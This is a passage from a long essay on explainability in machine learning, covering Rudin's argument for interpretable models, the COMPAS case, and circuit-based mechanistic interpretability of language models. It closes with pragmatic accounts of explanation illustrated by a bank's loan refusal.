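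Both COMPAS and the rule lists gave more false alarms for black defendants than for white ones, so transparency did not remove the racial disparity. But anyone can see that the three-rule list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record, and can object to it. Rudin and colleagues value the list because people can criticize it, though they say they are not recommending it for use.

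Rudin also argues that complicated scores invite mistakes. COMPAS collects more than 130 answers. If each has a 1 percent chance of a typing error, the chance that a form contains at least one is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent. However, equivant's response to the *Science Advances* article had already stated that most of the questions concern a defendant's needs and that the risk score has only six inputs. Some of those inputs combine several answers. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the score for violent offenses uses at most 26 of the 137 variables. With 26 answers, about 23 percent of forms would contain a relevant error. CORELS needs only three facts, so the figure would be 3 percent. The simpler model would still be less prone to error, but the gap is much smaller than Rudin suggested.

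Secrecy also makes it harder for judges to account for facts a model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is and leaves judges to consider this themselves. A judge who doesn't know how many points the defendant received for age or earlier crimes has nothing to compare it with when deciding how much it should count.

COMPAS is an imperfect example for the wider argument because it seems to be a black box only because the company keeps its formula secret. Rudin acknowledges that, judging by its documentation, the model would be interpretable if the company published it. The case is therefore stronger evidence against secret formulas than against explaining neural networks. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft study of a jail that uses the tool to assign security levels, reports that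 its weights are still proprietary.

### Whether transparency costs accuracy

Rudin argues that a more accurate model isn't always harder to understand, though many researchers assume it must be. She makes this claim especially for structured data with meaningful features, such as the bank's columns for income and debt. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1 percent of one another on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that transparent models did just as well as black boxes on the competition's data, and one that Rudin helped build won a prize.

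Rudin gives a technical reason to expect that an accurate model can also be transparent. A finite dataset rarely determines one best model, and many models with different formulas may fit it almost equally well. The larger and more varied this collection, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. An accurate transparent model is therefore likely in many fields but not guaranteed, and finding one may require a great deal of computation.

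The evidence on whether interpretable models are less accurate is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than trees and rule lists, but only by a limited amount. It also describes a study of policy applications that found no direct trade-off. That study found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable, which poses a problem for Rudin's argument.

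*XNNTab* (2025) compares three black boxes with three interpretable models on seven datasets, using the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The best black box beat the best interpretable model on six datasets, by between 0.004 and 0.064, and lost on the seventh by 0.001. These narrow margins depend largely on counting XNNTab itself as interpretable. It is a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder, a component meant to separate the network's internal activity into features that people can recognize. If only logistic regression and decision trees count as interpretable, the black boxes win on all seven datasets, by between 0.015 and 0.190.

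Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran a much larger benchmark, with 16 interpretable methods and 216 real datasets. Nine methods predicted quantities on 137 of the datasets, and seven made yes-or-no predictions on the other 79. Billa and colleagues compared the methods with one another and not with black boxes, so the benchmark cannot show how much accuracy the bank would lose by giving up its network. (They do cite a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.)

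In the benchmark, accuracy depended on the choice of transparent model. The most accurate methods for predicting quantities were Explainable Boosting Machines, which add up a learned curve for each feature and sometimes for pairs of features, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. Plain linear models were among the least accurate. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant will repay, Explainable Boosting Machines were slightly ahead, and the results of most other methods overlapped too much to rank them.

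There were also trade-offs between transparent models. Adding squares and products of features to a linear model made it more accurate but much longer. An algorithm that searches for the best small decision tree produced far more compact trees than the standard method, but they were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train. Billa and colleagues call this extra training time an "interpretability tax", though it may hardly matter to a bank that retrains a model once a month.

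Lipton cautions that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that outperforms people at complex tasks. A transparent model may win doctors' trust sooner, but patients could be worse off if it predicts less accurately. Rudin considers two possible rules. The stronger would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organizations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems to fit the evidence better, because the loss of accuracy varies between datasets, and a bank, for example, can measure its own loss only by trying an interpretable model on its data.

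### A test for inherent explainability

All these comparisons assume it is already clear which models count as interpretable. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) criticize researchers for relying mostly on intuition to decide this, and propose a criterion for "inherent explainability" that a regulator could check. The term applies to a whole model, not to single predictions.

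The method starts with a graph of the model, in which each node is an input or an operation and each connection carries data. Someone then divides the graph into parts and annotates each with a hypothesis about what it does and evidence for that hypothesis. The evidence may be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the part and observing what changes. Further annotations state how the parts combine, level by level, until one covers the entire model from inputs to outputs. A model meets the criterion if valid annotations cover every node and every combination.

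For the bank's four-parameter sum, one annotation would be that each €1,000 of debt lowers the score by half a point, with the coefficient as evidence. Income and years in the job would get similar annotations. A final annotation, that the model adds the three contributions to a constant, is necessary because someone who knew only the separate effect of each factor wouldn't know whether the model added or multiplied them.

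The step also explains Lipton's doubt about large linear models. With 10,000 features, each coefficient is still easy to describe, but knowing that all 10,000 contributions add up gives a reader almost no insight into the whole model. Grouping the features into, say, demographics, laboratory values and medications might solve this if the groups are meaningful, but Merry and colleagues expect that arbitrary features often will not form such groups.

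They reach a similar verdict on dense neural networks, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. A small one with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections. These have 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, possible subsets, too many to search for meaningful parts. The number of subsets alone doesn't make a network hard to divide, because a weighted sum of 336 terms has just as many and splits easily into its terms. The bigger problem is that the layout of a dense network gives no hint of where to divide it. In a sparse network, where most of the possible connections are missing, the remaining ones suggest boundaries.

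Merry and colleagues apply the criterion to PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use. It has 12 predictors and three interaction terms. Their explanation has 12 annotations for the predictors, four for clinically meaningful groups of predictors, and one for the whole model. According to the annotation for age, for example, each additional year raises the risk by about 7 to 8 percent. The three researchers used generative AI tools to write the first draft and checked it against the original publications.

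They call a model explainable if such an account exists, and explained once someone has produced and verified it. On this view, PREDICT is both. If the bank told a refused applicant only that its model is explainable, it would still have to provide the explanation. The distinction also makes it possible to report partial progress by counting the parts and combinations that already have valid annotations.

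The criterion leaves much to judgment. It requires that the audience understand the explanation and accept the kind of evidence used, but Merry and colleagues set no measure of understanding and do not address how to judge whether an explanation is useful. They say the criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in another way.

A model can be understandable and still be wrong about the world. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have endangered them. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" would be an accurate description of the model, but it would probably alarm a doctor who read it.

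Merry and colleagues are more accepting of post-hoc methods than Rudin is. They accept a feature attribution as evidence for a hypothesis about what the model does, but not as an explanation by itself, because it contains no such hypothesis.

### Larger networks and language models

Language models are a hard case for this view. They work on text rather than a few columns of data with obvious meanings, and ordinary training produces the kind of dense web of connections that OpenAI described in its 2025 work on sparse circuits.

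Rudin argues that some interpretability can be built even into networks for difficult inputs, such as images. A prototype network learns typical parts of each class from its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and chooses a class from a weighted sum of the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are derived from. Because the network uses the similarities to choose the class, the explanation is not post-hoc. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, and a viewer may not know why two patches are scored as similar. In Lipton's terms, the weighted sum is decomposable, but the steps before it may not be.

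Researchers have also used explanation by example with foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance for use on many tasks. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) applies it to tables of data by making predictions depend explicitly on particular training cases. A loan officer could then see which past borrowers a refusal was based on.

Sparse networks seem the most direct route to language models that people can understand. With the criterion that Merry and colleagues propose, researchers could measure how much they have explained of a network like those in OpenAI's sparse-circuits work. Merry and colleagues think the same kind of graph can represent the transformer, the design behind most language models, and they regard research on its circuits as a source of partial explanations. They also warn that annotations take a lot of time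 to write and verify, and that no current tools make this easier.

An organization can also follow Rudin's advice by not letting a language model make the decision. The bank could use the model to extract income and debt from an applicant's documents, then enter the figures into its four-parameter sum. The language model would still be opaque, but an employee could check the extracted figures against the documents and calculate the decision by hand.

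## Explanation as the discovery of a causal mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how a language model or another dense network reaches its decisions. They identify the internal parts that cause a behavior, and change those parts to confirm their roles. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) connects this work with an older idea in the philosophy of science, that to explain something is to show how organized parts and their activities produce it. People can also use such an explanation to predict what would happen if they interfered with one of the parts.

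A researcher with this aim would want to know which units in the bank's network respond to an applicant's debt, where their output goes, and whether altering that output changes the verdict. Surrogate (c) would not satisfy this researcher, however often it agreed with the network.

### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the same model. For example, a language model should continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

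1. In the clean run, the model processes this sentence and the researcher records its internal values.
2. In the corrupt run, the model processes a version that lacks the relevant information, for instance one with three unrelated names, so that no name is the obvious answer.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the original sentence again, but the researcher replaces the output of one component with its value from the corrupt run. The model computes everything after that component as usual.

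If the preference for "Mary" drops sharply, the answer depended on information from that component. A researcher can also start from the corrupt sentence and restore one clean value. Roughly, removing a value tests whether it is necessary for the answer, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient. The results can differ depending on whether the component is set to zero, to its average or to its value on another sentence.

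### A circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used such interventions to study how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task they called indirect object identification. They measured the logit difference, which is the score the model gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

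GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backward, asking at each step which heads directly affected those they had already found. For this they used path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They arrived at a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for the behavior, with 26 heads. Its main groups carry out a simple procedure:

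- duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on its earlier position;
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") use this to turn later heads away from "John";
- name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Other heads were harder to explain. Two of them consistently made the right answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against serious mistakes. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. They suspected that this backup behavior came from dropout, which encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. Someone who had only disabled the name movers might have concluded that they hardly mattered.

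### Three tests of the circuit

Because of these backup heads, Wang and colleagues wanted more than a circuit that performs the task. They called the whole model M, the circuit C, and the average logit difference F. To run the circuit alone, they replaced every outside head's output with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names.

*Faithfulness*, in their sense, requires

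|F(M) − F(C)|

to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance. This is closer to fidelity than to faithfulness as other researchers use the word, since it compares results and not the process behind them. It is also an average, which can hide individual sentences on which the circuit fails. A smaller circuit without the backup heads did about equally well.

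*Completeness* requires that, for every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small, where C \ K means the circuit without those heads. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, either of which can do the whole task. One of them alone would pass the test of faithfulness. But if a researcher removes that circuit's heads from both C and M, nothing is left of C, while the model still succeeds by the other route. The difference is then large, which exposes the omission. For the circuit in GPT-2 small, the differences were small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. A deliberate search for bad cases found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. So the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, and Wang and colleagues could not say what most of these sets had in common.

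*Minimality* requires that, for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads in it for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. In other words, removing v must make a difference at least once certain other heads are gone, since a backup might otherwise conceal its contribution. Every head made some difference, though for the weakest it was only about 1 percent of the original logit difference.

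Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it includes every component the model uses for the task, whereas Gilpin and colleagues judge a description's completeness by how many situations it lets someone anticipate. The rule "find the name that occurs only once" predicts GPT-2 small's choice between the two names in about 99 percent of these sentences, so for this task it is fairly complete in Gilpin and colleagues' sense, but it doesn't mention any heads. Conversely, a circuit could pass all three tests without revealing anything about the model's behavior on other tasks. The model also needs more than the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues left its other main components, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in place throughout, and the model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

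The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a new weakness in the model. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they added a sentence about Mary, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Adding a sentence about John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, but knowing the mechanism gave them a reason to look for it.

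### From attention heads to attribution graphs

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so later methods automate the search. One of them, ACDC, goes through a model's connections and removes those that affect the output least when patched. Researchers have also looked for better units for describing circuits, because a single attention head or neuron often does several unrelated things.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses learned features, which are patterns of internal activity that are each meant to correspond to one concept. They are different from the input features in the loan example. The method trains a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs while using only a few of its millions of features at a time. Replacing the MLPs with this network produces a replacement model. The best replacement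 for an 18-layer language model chose the same next word as the original in 50 percent of test cases. The test excluded words that the original got wrong or was very sure of, so these were relatively difficult cases.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed, as error terms. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only on that prompt. The match is not evidence that the two work in the same way, because the error terms would produce it even for a poor transcoder.

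The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much the words of the prompt, the active features and the error terms contribute to one another and to the output. They discard the weaker nodes, group similar features by hand, and test the result by suppressing or amplifying features in the original model. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path led from "plays" and "sport" to features for sports in general, and another from Jordan's name to features for basketball. Suppressing the start of either path made "basketball" much less likely but had less effect on the other path, as expected from the graph. They also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds numbers using parallel paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum.

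In one graph for the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, about 61 percent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The rest came from error terms, which nobody can interpret. The same graph scored 0.80 on a more lenient measure that gives credit for partial explanations, which Ameisen and colleagues call "completeness", in yet another sense of the word. Discarding the weaker nodes of a graph typically reduces the behavior explained by 20 percent. Both scores describe the replacement model, not the original. When the researchers suppressed features in the original model, the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

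Some graphs explain almost nothing. When the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace why it refused. For a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had marked B as correct, but not how it had identified B as correct. The important computation happened in the model's attention patterns, which the method took as given. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later extended the method to explain attention patterns too, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the basic method available for models with public weights.

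Work from 2026 has not settled which parts circuits should be built from. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, so circuits may not need specially learned features, whereas Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly inferior to their transcoders. Error terms also remain a problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing them from one kind of feature circuit severely disrupts the model, so the part people can interpret depends on a part they cannot. A preliminary note by Goel, Kauvar and Turner, *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, is more encouraging because it links a feature's connections in the network to what happens when someone manipulates the feature. Mechanisms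 can also be described without circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work from the 1990s that described a network as a machine moving between a finite number of states.

### What makes a mechanism a good explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the fullest philosophical defense of this approach. It argues that a network that performs well on new data must have picked up some of the structure in its training data, so its internal computations amount to an implicit explanation of its outputs, which researchers can extract. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer.

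By their definition, a mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself, not the software around it. It must refer to things that exist in the network, follow an unbroken chain from cause to effect, and make predictions that could turn out false. Surrogate (c) makes testable predictions but isn't a mechanistic explanation, because the bank's network doesn't contain a three-term sum.

Several explanations may meet these conditions and still conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two research teams who studied the same task and proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. To choose between such rivals, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues", properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, success on new data and appeal to general laws. Another is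 being hard to vary. If Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observations and k(E) is its complexity, E is hard to vary when no small edit would increase

log Acc(E) − k(E).

Co-explanation is how much better E predicts the observations x₁ to xₙ together than one at a time:

log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))].

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find circuits strong on accuracy and testability, but weak on co-explanation and general laws. Researchers tend to explain one task at a time and seldom ask how the circuit for that task relates to other circuits. The criticism seems fair, although the circuit in GPT-2 small did contain induction heads, a type of attention head already known from other work, in an unexpected role.

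Some researchers prefer a method called compact proofs, which turns an explanation of a model into a mathematical guarantee of the model's minimum accuracy. A better explanation guarantees a higher minimum or needs less computation to prove it. In 2025 nobody knew how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one, and the most useful level depends on what they want to do. On this view, researchers should judge a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. The disagreement over whether neurons or learned features are the right parts might then have no single answer.

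### Many circuits for one behavior

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) presents the evidence that is hardest for the mechanistic view to accommodate. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit, including one that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for each of the two acceptable combinations separately. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know which method their network used.

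They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places whose values changed under intervention as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. Larger networks had more explanations, and training on several tasks at once reduced the number. No network they trained had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

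One reason for the abundance is that researchers have to decide what a neuron's values mean. Suppose a neuron has the value 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If the researcher treats any value above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If the threshold is 1.5, it computes AND. One could also say that the neuron counts how many inputs are 1, and that OR and AND are crude descriptions of this. So some of the abundance may come from forcing a yes-or-no description onto the network. The 85 circuits also only had to produce the correct output, which is a weaker test than the three criteria that Wang and colleagues used.

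Stricter tests on real language models still find more than one circuit for the same behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports circuits that overlap very little but are each faithful, sparse and complete for the same task. It finds no indispensable components, even for indirect object identification. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families, and found alternative circuits often when a model was unsure of its answer and less often when it was confident.

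One reply is that different circuits may be samples of a single mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using words of different frequency. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked for common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. The procedure was able to detect differences, since it found one in small models trained to follow two different rules. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran a functional test on its own circuits and found they were not interchangeable. Whether two circuits are the same mechanism therefore seems to need checking case by case.

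A pragmatist can reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but less helpful to the bank's auditor, who wants to know whether the network uses applicants' postcodes. Finding a circuit that reproduces the refusals without using postcodes would not show that the network ignores them, because another circuit might use them.

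The pluralism that Williams and colleagues favor does not fully answer the objection either, because Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the type of simplification fixed, so their explanations compete at the same level. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that some multiplicity is unavoidable. An interpretation has to assume a particular level of detail, or any two models with the same outputs could count as having the same interpretation.

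*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts that a network may run one particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can identify it, but argues that anyone who claims to have found the algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Choosing the simplest explanation does not always work. The paper describes a model with two equally simple explanations that are mirror images of each other. A published circuit is therefore good evidence that certain parts can produce a behavior, but weaker evidence that no other parts do.

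### Mechanisms that few people can read

Even a unique and accurate circuit might not help many people understand the model. After the weaker nodes are removed, an attribution graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues say their published accounts are simplified stories of what the graphs contain. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph.

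Experts can mislabel features. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check what each feature did on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabeled several features when they relied only on examples of text. For example, they had thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. Researchers can't check features for vaguer concepts, such as the various reasons for refusing a request, in this way.

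Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the worse possibility that models rely on "alien concepts" that no explanation could make understandable to people. They call the opposite conjecture Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form holds that people can understand most of what matters in such a system's behavior, given enough time and good tools. They say the field depends on this being true, but they don't argue for it. Lillicrap and Kording's comparison of image recognition with Go suggests a more ordinary difficulty, in which every concept is familiar but there are too many to take in.

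Such a circuit would be high in completeness and low in interpretability, in the terms of Gilpin and colleagues. Low interpretability need not make it a worse scientific explanation. Williams and colleagues distinguish explanations for theorists from explanations for the public, and place mechanistic interpretability in the first group. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that the best explanation depends on what its readers already know and what they want to do with it. A refused applicant could do little with a graph of several hundred nodes, and an expert who condensed it into a sentence would have to choose what to leave out.

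## Explanation as an answer fitted to the person who asks

An expert who condenses a circuit for a refused applicant needs a way to decide what to keep. Some researchers and philosophers would start from the applicant. They judge an explanation by whether it answers the person's question, in terms the person can follow, and well enough for what the person wants to do next. Nyrup and Robinson (2022) call their version of this view explanatory pragmatism. They give explainability a single definition, but whether a system meets it depends on the audience, context and purpose. The bank's network might be explainable to customers who want to know what to change, but not to customers who suspect discrimination.

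Gilpin and colleagues hold that how simple a description must be depends on its audience, but they measure its completeness against the model. Pragmatists think that which omissions matter also depends on what the audience is asking.

### Why refused rather than granted?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complains that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. The people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help a layperson. Miller concentrates on everyday explanations, which concern why a particular thing happened, and draws four main findings.

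The first is that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and Miller calls the alternative they have in mind the foil. To see how the foil changes the explanation, suppose the bank has replaced its network with the four-parameter sum, in which each €1,000 of debt subtracts half a point and each year in the current job adds one. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. The applicant owes €40,000, has been in the job for two years and scores 52.

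| The applicant's question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the bank refuse me instead of granting the loan? | The score was 8 points short. With €16,000 less debt, the bank would have granted it. |
| Why did it refuse me and not my colleague, who earns the same, owes €35,000 and has been here for ten years? | The colleague scored 62.5. Of the 10.5 points between the two, 8 come from years in the job and 2.5 from debt. |
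| Why did it refuse me when it lent to somebody with identical figures last year? | The bank has since raised its threshold from 50 points to 60. |

All three answers are true of the same refusal, but each would mislead someone who had asked one of the other questions. "Debt mattered most" is a reasonable short answer to the first question but a wrong answer to the second. The third answer mentions no facts about the applicant. If explanations are contrastive, somebody has to pick a comparison, so the dependence of SHAP's scores on the reference group is not in itself a defect. The mistake would be to pick a comparison that the applicant didn't ask about.

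Miller's second finding is that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and are used to selecting one or two causes from a very large number. In the first row of the table, eight more years in the job would have closed the gap just as well as €16,000 less debt. The bank would probably mention the debt, because the applicant can reduce it. Miller's survey covers several factors that guide this selection, including how abnormal a cause is and whether anyone could control it. Miller also stresses that cognitive biases influence the selection.

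The third finding is that probabilities probably don't matter much. Miller accepts that truth and likelihood are important, but reports that people find statistical generalizations unsatisfying as explanations unless they come with a cause. This is awkward for a bank, whose model consists of statistical generalizations. "People with debts like yours default twice as often" doesn't explain why they default. However, the applicant asked about the refusal, and the bank can say exactly what caused it: the debt took the score below 60. If the applicant then asks why indebted people default, the answer has to come from outside the model.

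Finally, explanations are social. One person passes knowledge to another, usually in something like a conversation, and adapts it to what the other seems to believe already. A loan officer who notices that the applicant already knows about the debt can skip it and explain the new threshold. A printed letter can't adapt, so the bank would have to guess the applicant's question in advance or let the applicant write back.

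Miller treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing, roughly how well a person can understand a decision in a given context. Explanation is one way to bring about that understanding, by explicitly telling someone. Miller therefore doesn't share Gilpin and colleagues' distinction between the interpretable and the explainable, but does distinguish explanation from justification. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, and need not describe how it was reached. "Loans to people with this much debt often fail" might justify the refusal even if the network had relied on the applicant's postcode. An applicant could reasonably want either, but a bank that gives only a justification hasn't answered a request for an explanation.

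### Understanding through false descriptions

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers should decide what it means to understand a model before they look for ways to explain it. One reason Páez gives is that explanations of opaque networks usually cannot be factive, meaning that both the statement of what happened and the statement of why are true. Even someone with all the weights cannot trace a particular decision through the hidden layers. The philosophy of science traditionally requires explanations to be factive because otherwise the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would count as a genuine explanation of fire.

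Understanding may be less demanding about truth. Páez cites philosophers who hold that only the central propositions behind it have to be true, and others who don't require even that. Elgin, who is in the second group, calls the idealizations of science "felicitous falsehoods". Students, for example, learn something about how real gases behave from a model in which molecules take up no space.

Páez's other reasons concern the people involved. A science student is expected to become an expert eventually, but a doctor or parole officer who uses a black-box model is not expected to become a computer scientist. An explanation also doesn't lead directly to trust, because trusting an output means deciding to act on it, and that decision depends partly on a person's goals, resources and attitude to risk. For example, two doctors might understand a diagnosis equally well, but only one might be willing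 to operate.

The argument from truth is weaker now than it was in 2019. Páez points out that many networks involve randomness, but most of it arises when engineers train and test them. A trained credit model will normally give the same applicant the same score every time. Researchers have also traced some outputs to particular components, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. Their accounts are incomplete and took a lot of work, so there is still a good case for simpler descriptions that are partly false. But that case now rests more on saving effort and making explanations readable than on the impossibility of finding anything true.

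*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) uses the same idea to defend surrogate models. Critics object that a surrogate works quite differently from the black box, so it can offer only rationalizations, in the everyday sense of reasons invented afterwards. Fleisher replies that idealized scientific models also misrepresent their objects and still provide genuine understanding.

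The comparison with science is only partly apt. A physicist who treats a gas as ideal knows which assumptions are false and roughly when they start to matter, for example at high pressure. An applicant with surrogate (c), the three-term sum, probably knows neither. Whether a falsehood matters also depends on the question. The bank's network does not add up three terms, but this hardly matters to an applicant who wants to know how much debt to pay off, as long as the surrogate gets that amount right. If the network also uses postcodes, though, the same surrogate would mislead an auditor on the point at issue. So would Rudin's imagined surrogate, which wrongly attributed predictions to race. The rule that only the central propositions need to be true therefore seems workable, but applying it requires first settling what the question is.

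### Mechanism and meaning

Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes explainability from interpretability, which Miller treats as the same, in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For Broniatowski, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation tells a person what the output means, given the system's purpose and the person's goals. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

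The distinction comes from fuzzy-trace theory in experimental psychology, which holds that people store information both in a precise "verbatim" form and as a "gist", its simple meaning. A beachgoer might see a detailed rainfall forecast and take from it only that there is essentially no chance of rain. A meteorologist who looked at the coefficients of the same forecasting model might recognize an approaching cold front and make other plans. Broniatowski argues that people make decisions mostly on the gist, and that mechanisms are more useful to specialists who want to find faults. People also differ in how much detail they like and can use, so developers should adapt a system's output to its users.

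In the loan case, "your debt took your score below 60" would be an explanation, while "the bank doubts that you could repay a loan of this size, so try a smaller one" would be an interpretation. An applicant can act on the interpretation without knowing anything about the score. But if the bank has recorded somebody else's debt in the file of an applicant who owes nothing, the applicant would notice the mistake from an explanation that mentions a debt of €40,000, but not from advice to try a smaller loan.

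Broniatowski's interpretation is also further from the model than anything Gilpin and colleagues call interpretable. Their interpretable description may be crude, but it still describes how the system works, whereas Broniatowski's interpretation need not describe the system at all. Adding detail to it would not turn it into an explanation, because people form interpretations and explanations in parallel.

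### Whether the purpose needs an explanation

If explanations matter because of what people do with them, people might sometimes manage without one. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that the concept is needed, arguing that "interpretability" and related terms have no clear meaning and that other methods can often deal with the problems that make people want interpretability, such as unjustified or discriminatory decisions.

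A regulator who wants to know whether the bank's network treats women worse can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, or in details that tend to go with it. ProPublica's comparison of error rates for COMPAS likewise needed no access to the formula. Krishnan's argument seems largely right for questions about many decisions at once, but it has less force for one applicant who wants to dispute one decision. If the bank has mixed up two people's files, an applicant harmed by the mistake needs to know which facts the bank used, and statistics showing that it treats most customers fairly won't help.

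### What the law asks for

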